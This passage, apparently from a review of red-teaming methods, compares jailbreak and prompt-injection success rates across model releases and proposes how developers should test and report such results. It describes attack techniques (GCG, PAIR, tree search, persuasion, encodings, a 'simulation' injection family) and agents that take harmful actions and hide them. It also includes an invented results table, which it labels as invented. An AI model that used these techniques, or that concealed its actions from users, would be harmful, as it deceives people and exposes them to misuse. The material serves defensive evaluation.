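In *REPRO*, by contrast, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) observed that attacks found on older versions of xAI's Grok often worked on newer ones with minimal adaptation, and they suggest that some weaknesses persist through updates. They say they didn't measure this systematically. Their program could also start from attacks that had worked earlier and keep changing them until its judge accepted one, so a success on a newer Grok doesn't show how much the old attack contributed.

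Both observations could be true. A new release may block the exact wording of an attack but still be vulnerable to a slightly changed version. That would also fit the results for prompt injection, where replayed contest attacks almost never worked on recent Gemini models but attackers that could adapt often succeeded. To measure how much the old attacks help, researchers would have to give an attacker the same number of attempts with and without them. Mitra's replays allowed no changes, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not include a comparison run without the old attacks.

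### From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports a similar reversal among three Claude models. Fable 5 was the hardest to break, and the newer Fable 5.1 was the easiest. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every reply that a first program had flagged, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of them rated the reply harmful.

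| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The first two attacks adapt to the model's replies, while fixed disguises, such as ciphers, split-up text and standard role-play templates, do not. Franco concludes that safety training has largely stopped fixed disguises from working, as they are well documented. The table exaggerates the gap between disguises and tree search because it counts each of six disguises as a separate attempt, but counts a request only once for tree search, which tries many prompts. Even if all 80 successes with disguises against Opus 4.8 came from different requests, disguises worked on only 1.0% of requests, about an eighth of the rate for tree search.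 The PAIR figures are rough because those tests covered only some of the requests, and not the same ones for each model.

Within the ten categories, weaknesses moved in both directions. These are the rates for tree search.

| Type of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Crime and fraud | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
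| Hate speech and other social harms | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Misinformation and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |

From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the falls in the first three rows are far too large to be chance, but the rise in misinformation and politics, from 29 successes to 39, could be chance. The rise was clearer for repeated rewriting, which succeeded on 63 of roughly 990 requests about social harms against Opus 4.8 and on 91 against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 then improved further on child safety but lost nearly all of the earlier gain on crime and fraud. The worst of the 55 subcategories was different for each model: phishing and ransomware for Opus 4.8 (26.7%), misinformation for Fable 5 (21.7%) and psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1 (45.6%).

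Part of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from not replying. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts with tree search or persuasion, Fable 5 in 56.1% and Fable 5.1 in 76.4%. The published rates imply that under tree search alone, Opus 4.8 replied about 84% of the time and Fable 5 about 52%. If Fable 5 had replied as often as Opus 4.8 and its replies had been harmful at the same rate, tree search would have succeeded on about 8.2% of requests, close to the 8.5% for Opus 4.8. Failure to reply accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between the two models under tree search. With persuasion, the same calculation raises Fable 5's rate only from 0.4% to 0.7%, compared with 3.0% for Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 does seem to have been better at resisting persuasion when it replied.

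This adjustment isn't exact, because the models may have replied to different requests. If Fable 5 left the most dangerous requests unanswered, the ones it answered were milder. A comparison limited to requests that all three models answered would be fairer.

Franco treats the missing replies as refusals by the model, but a written refusal would also count as a reply. Anthropic's filters may have caused some of the empty replies. The largest improvement was in cybersecurity, which those filters specifically cover, so it may reflect the filters more than the model. Franco accessed all three models through an outside service and can't separate the filters' effects from the model's own behavior.

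The newer attacker model used against Fable 5.1 could also explain part of its high attack success rates. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success about equally for every method, but success rose 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for tree search. But a better attacker might help persuasion more, because persuasion gets only one attempt, while tree search gets several chances to correct a weak prompt. The fall in child safety failures is stronger evidence that the model changed, since a better attacker shouldn't make a target look safer. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

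The ranking also depends somewhat on how many of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5 was the safest model at every threshold. Fable 5.1 was the least safe when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was slightly worse when the threshold was one or two.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 release supports part of Franco's result. In Anthropic's tests, the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. A persuasive rewrite is a single request, so it is plausible that the 5.1 model handles such rewrites worse than earlier models, even without a stronger attacker.

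The cards also describe mixed changes in earlier releases. Anthropic found Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 on attacks against agents, although Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection. One of the larger improvements was in coding tasks, where adaptive prompt injections succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but performed comparably in long conversations about harmful topics. Its card for Opus 5 likewise describes performance in long conversations as in line with that of Opus 4.8, with fewer failures on questions about elections.

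Several of these improvements depend on which product people use the model through. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Opus 5 and the 5.1 release handled harmful requests. A business that builds on the model without that prompt doesn't get this improvement. Anthropic had largely dealt with some of Mythos 5's problems by changing the system prompt, and planned to address them in the training of later models.

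OpenAI is clearer than most developers about whether it changed the model or the system around it. For GPT-5.6 it mainly strengthened the surrounding system, such as by adding classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra it put more work into the model itself. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits new safety training for the improvement, which it says also holds over longer interactions.

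Unlike outside testers, a developer testing its own model knows which safeguards were switched on. But it also chooses the attacks and may have trained the new model on similar ones. The 91.5% figure also covers only cyber requests. In Franco's tests, the Claude model with the best cybersecurity result was the worst of the three on misinformation.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The clearest sign of progress from a government tester comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for the second of two systems as for the first. The institute doesn't name the systems or say that one company made both, so the second may not be the successor of the first. Testers only had to use a publicly known weakness on the first system, but they had to invent a new attack for the second. Part of the increase may therefore come from the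 lack of a known attack to copy, and a published one could bring the time down again until the developer blocked it.

Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Davies contrasts 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Progress was also much slower for open models, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer can't repair copies that have already been downloaded. The institute's data end in October 2025, before the release of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6.

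The institute also repeats Wei and colleagues' warning that a release can become easier to break if its model learns a language or encoding that the monitoring model can't read.

A more recent outside test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak.

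Franco's automated attacks broke Fable 5 hundreds of times, often on the first step of the search, but Franco used a different standard for success. To count on the leaderboard, a single method must work reliably in three heavily defended areas, whereas Franco counted any single success across ten kinds of harm. The results agree in cybersecurity, where the two overlap most, and where only 4 of Franco's 1,450 attempts with tree search or persuasion succeeded against Fable 5.

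## What red-teaming should test and report

Outside testers often can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack, or whether a new release did worse only because the attacker had improved. A developer can avoid both problems because it holds the weights, controls the filters and can run the same attacks on every version. It first has to decide what the testing is for. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some red-teaming only looks for examples of failure and needs no numbers. To compare models, a developer has to measure how often failures happen, which requires defining in advance what counts as a successful attack, which requests the test represents, and what information and resources the attacker may use.

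### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer has a small, a medium and a large model, each in a base and a tuned version. The developer writes 200 cases for each kind of pressure and tests every model on the same cases.

| Pressure | Attacker and budget | How the developer judges success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | No attacker, 50 replies per request | Model judge, then a person |
| Optimised strings | GCG on the model's own weights, 500 steps from three starting strings, 40 requests only | Model judge, then a person |
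| Persuasive rewording | The same attacker model for every target, 50 attempts | Model judge, then a person |
| Encoded request | A fixed set of encodings, 50 attempts | Model judge, then a person |
| Instructions planted in documents | The same attacker model, 50 attempts | A program checks what the agent did |
| User backs a wrong answer | A scripted user, one exchange | Comparison with the answer given without pressure |

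The plain requests are a control, since an attack adds nothing if it does no better than repeating the plain request 50 times. A person checks the judge's flags because false alarms add up over 50 attempts. If the person overturns a flag, the attack on that request continues.

The developer presents each case to the base models inside a sample conversation, so that they behave roughly like assistants. It doesn't test them with optimised strings or persuasion, because they have no trained refusals to overcome. It runs all the tests with its filters off, then repeats those of the large tuned model with the filters on.

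These are invented results with the filters off.

| Pressure | Small base | Small tuned | Medium base | Medium tuned | Large base | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 88% | 18% | 93% | 9% | 96% | 4% |
| Optimised strings | – | 85% | – | 60% | – | 35% |
| Persuasive rewording | – | 45% | – | 43% | – | 41% |
| Encoded request | 1% | 2% | 26% | 24% | 70% | 18% |
| Planted instructions | 10% | 29% | 22% | 55% | 37% | 28% |
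| User backs a wrong answer | 24% | 31% | 22% | 19% | 23% | 9% |
| Harmless requests refused | – | 3% | – | 5% | – | 14% |

The base models help explain the failure rates on encoded requests. The small tuned model fails on only 2% of these requests, but its base model fails on 1%, so neither can read them. The medium tuned model fails about as often as its base model, which suggests that safety training didn't cover encodings. The large base model fails on 70% and the tuned one on 18%, so at that size the training prevents most of the failures.

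Persuasion seems to work slightly less well on larger models, but with 200 requests, the 4-point difference between the small and large models has a margin of error of about 10 points. The pattern is clearer for planted instructions. Tuning made the small and medium models follow them more often and the large model less often, so the developer should check what it did differently when tuning the large model.

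The large model also refuses 14% of harmless requests, so the developer should check how often it gives a harmful answer when it doesn't refuse.

### Reading a failed GCG run

GCG succeeded on 35% of the requests to the large tuned model. For the other 65%, the developer knows only that this search, with this target reply and budget, found no string that worked. The final loss gives some indication of whether those failures are due to the search or the model.

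A second check is to run the same search with randomly chosen replacement tokens. When random choice does as well as the gradient, as it did for Hofer and colleagues, the gradient isn't guiding the search, and a failed run is weak evidence about the model. Several short runs from different starting strings may then be a better use of computation than one long run.

*The Attacker Moves Second* calls gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommends attacks that work directly on text. Developers with access to the weights should still run gradient attacks, because they can expose damage that other tests miss. For example, the extra safety training of Qwen3 4B would have looked like an improvement if tested only with PAIR, but it left the model weaker against the gradient attack GCG. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reached a 96% success rate with a gradient attack on a defence that adds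 a protective prompt.

This test takes a manageable amount of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 GPU hours to run ten steps of GCG on 200 requests, compared with 0.5 to 1 hour for PAIR or templates. At that rate, 500 steps on 40 requests would take roughly 30 to 100 GPU hours for each starting string. The test is essential for a company that will release its weights, since anyone will be able to run the same search. For a closed model, it matters less than testing readable attacks, but only the developer can run it.

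### Small stand-ins, old attacks and new ones

Testing only a small model can miss failures in a large one. In the invented results, it would have missed the encoded requests entirely. Real tests show a similar problem with prompt injection. Hofer and colleagues optimised readable injections on three groups of tasks, then tried them on travel tasks that were not used in the search. On these tasks, the injections remained almost as effective against Qwen3 4B but never worked against GPT-5. The two models were also vulnerable to different kinds of injection, so a team that studied only the small one would have prepared for the wrong attacks. Small models are still useful for finding bugs in the test itself.

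Replaying old attacks takes little work and can reveal when a weakness the developer had fixed comes back, as seems to have happened with crime and fraud in Fable 5.1. The developer should replay each attack several times, because replies vary. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing in one replay but about a 3% chance of failing in five replays out of five. The developer should also keep some old attacks out of the training data, or a good result may only mean that the model has learned those examples.

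However, replays can't find new weaknesses. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known injections much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. These attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

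Published defences that do well on standard tests often fail against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time with attacks adapted to each one. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate was 2% with a standard set of injections and 96% with an adaptive search. A new release therefore needs both replays of old attacks, to check that known problems have stayed fixed, and a new search for other problems.

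### Experts, models and crowds

| Attackers | Main cost | What they cover well | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Hours or weeks of skilled work | New kinds of attack, and harms that take expertise to judge | Breadth, and enough trials for precise rates |
| Model attackers | Computation | Thousands of cases, repeated on every release | Ideas outside the attacker model's repertoire |
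| Public competitions | Prizes, staff and model use | Ideas from hundreds of people | Scenarios that few people choose to attack |

Two large comparisons of human and automated attacks seem to disagree. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people collectively succeeded in every case in a selected set of scenarios and defences, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,674 users of a platform with 30 attack challenges. But there, users who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6%.

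The comparisons measure different things. The first compares a crowd of more than 500 people with one program, and the crowd succeeds if any member does. The second compares individuals, and people also wrote the automated attacks. Only about 5% of users automated anything, and they were probably more skilled than average. They also made many more attempts, since the researchers classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated. Manual attackers still solved some creative challenges up to 5.2 times faster. A sensible division of labour is for people to find new approaches and for programs to try many variations of them.

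A model used to write attacks may refuse, and a tester who doesn't check for this could wrongly conclude that the target is safe. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to write injections, about 47% of its unsuccessful final attempts were empty or contained a refusal. Sometimes it wrote a working injection but added a warning to the target. Presenting the job as a defensive security test and penalising refusals reduced the 47% figure to about 23%. The judge that guided the search was also unreliable, since only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it counted as successes had worked.

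*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a way to collect varied human attacks without a judge to decide which ones succeed. Players of its online game try to make a model reveal a password, which they need to reach the next level, so a correct password shows that the attack succeeded. This method works only when a program can check whether the attacker achieved the goal.

### The 2026 prompt injection competition

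The public contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The agent called software tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15 and operated a computer in 8. The results leave out four scenarios from a trial round. Each contestant controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment, and could see the conversation up to that point. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a model scored the reply.

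Contestants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't choose targets by reputation. They could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 of about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of those submissions succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so the choice of denominator changes it fourfold.

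The concealment rule also lowers the rates, because it counts a harmful action only if the model hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action only about 24% of the time, so its rate of 0.5% implies it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. A company that worries about the damage itself should look at how often a model took the action, hidden or not.

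In two model families, the more capable models were harder to attack. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable than Nova 1 Premier and also harder to attack. Capability was a weak predictor of attack success across families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

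The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken the most robust models transferred best. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. The organisers conclude that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the pattern could also arise because contestants could adapt attacks that had already worked elsewhere, and because the people who broke Opus were probably the most skilled. Either way, a developer that wants attacks it can reuse on several models should build them against the most robust one.

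One family of near-identical attacks, based on the claim that the agent was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A few testers working on one product would have difficulty finding such a shared weakness.

The rates are not estimates of how often real agents get hijacked. Contestants knew more than most attackers would, the organisers asked companies to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. But contestants couldn't build up an attack over several turns. In replays, 16% of the attacks worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

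Competitions are a cheap way to find attacks that work. The prizes came to about $5 per successful attack. An earlier contest, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute, paid $171,800 for 62,000 successes, or about $3 each. Neither figure includes the cost of staff or of running the models.

### What a report should contain

A red-team report should let a reader work out which attacker each number describes. At a minimum, it needs:

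- Results for each attack class and each type of harm. In CAISI's tests, five injection tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but they ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.
- Success at several levels of effort, in attempts and, where possible, computation. When CAISI tried each of those attacks 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80%.
- The attacker model, its version and what it knew about the defences.
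- The judge's error rates for each model under test.
- The share of harmless requests that the model refused, and for agents, the share of ordinary tasks that they still completed.
- Results with outside safeguards off and on.

A red-teaming report should also state how uncertain each attack success rate is. If a developer spreads 200 requests over ten types of harm, each type gets 20. Two successes out of 20 is a 10% rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Even if none of the 200 requests succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. These intervals cover only the attacks that the testers tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that a test that finds no successful attack has only failed to show that the defence is broken.

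Very narrow intervals can be misleading too. The competition's success rate for agents using tools was 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. If that calculation treats the attempts as independent, the interval is too narrow, because one person may have submitted hundreds of variations on a single idea.

Developers should also keep a record of every attempt, including failed ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often couldn't correct an unfair comparison because the original researchers had not kept enough detail.

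### The case for one headline score

A buyer choosing between two models may not know how to use a table of 30 rates. A long table also lets a company advertise its best row. A single score with fixed weights is harder to manipulate and easier to track across releases. It is also more precise, because errors in different rows partly cancel out. In the worked example, the average of the six attack rows has a margin of error of about 3 points for each tuned model, compared with 6 or 7 for many single rows.

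But that average is 35% for both the small and the medium tuned model, which need different repairs because the small one fails against optimised strings and the medium one follows planted instructions. The average also weights all harms equally. In CAISI's example, the data-theft task succeeded less often than most but would do far more damage than a harmless email.

A headline score is useful for tracking one product over time on the same test, provided the developer sets the score's weights before seeing the results and also publishes the full table. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. That decision should depend on the worst result among the harms that matter for the product, because a good score on sycophancy doesn't make up for an agent that gives away passwords.

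### Guidance from official testers

CAISI recommends much of this plan, including attacks adapted to each model, repeated attempts, and results for individual tasks. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that competitions are especially valuable for models that already resist known attacks.

UK AISI concentrates on safeguards against misuse. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan and comes with a template of questions for developers. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that uses test results to show that a risk is acceptably low. A safety case addresses how low a success rate has to be before release, which success rates alone don't settle.

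General guidance on testing AI covers attacks less well. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a draft standard until March 2026. NIST has published statistical methods for estimating uncertainty and demonstrated them on tests of ability. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, explicitly leaves red-teaming out of its best-practice document, even the parts that a program could run. A developer that follows this guidance still has to decide how many attempts to allow, which attacker to use and when to stop looking.
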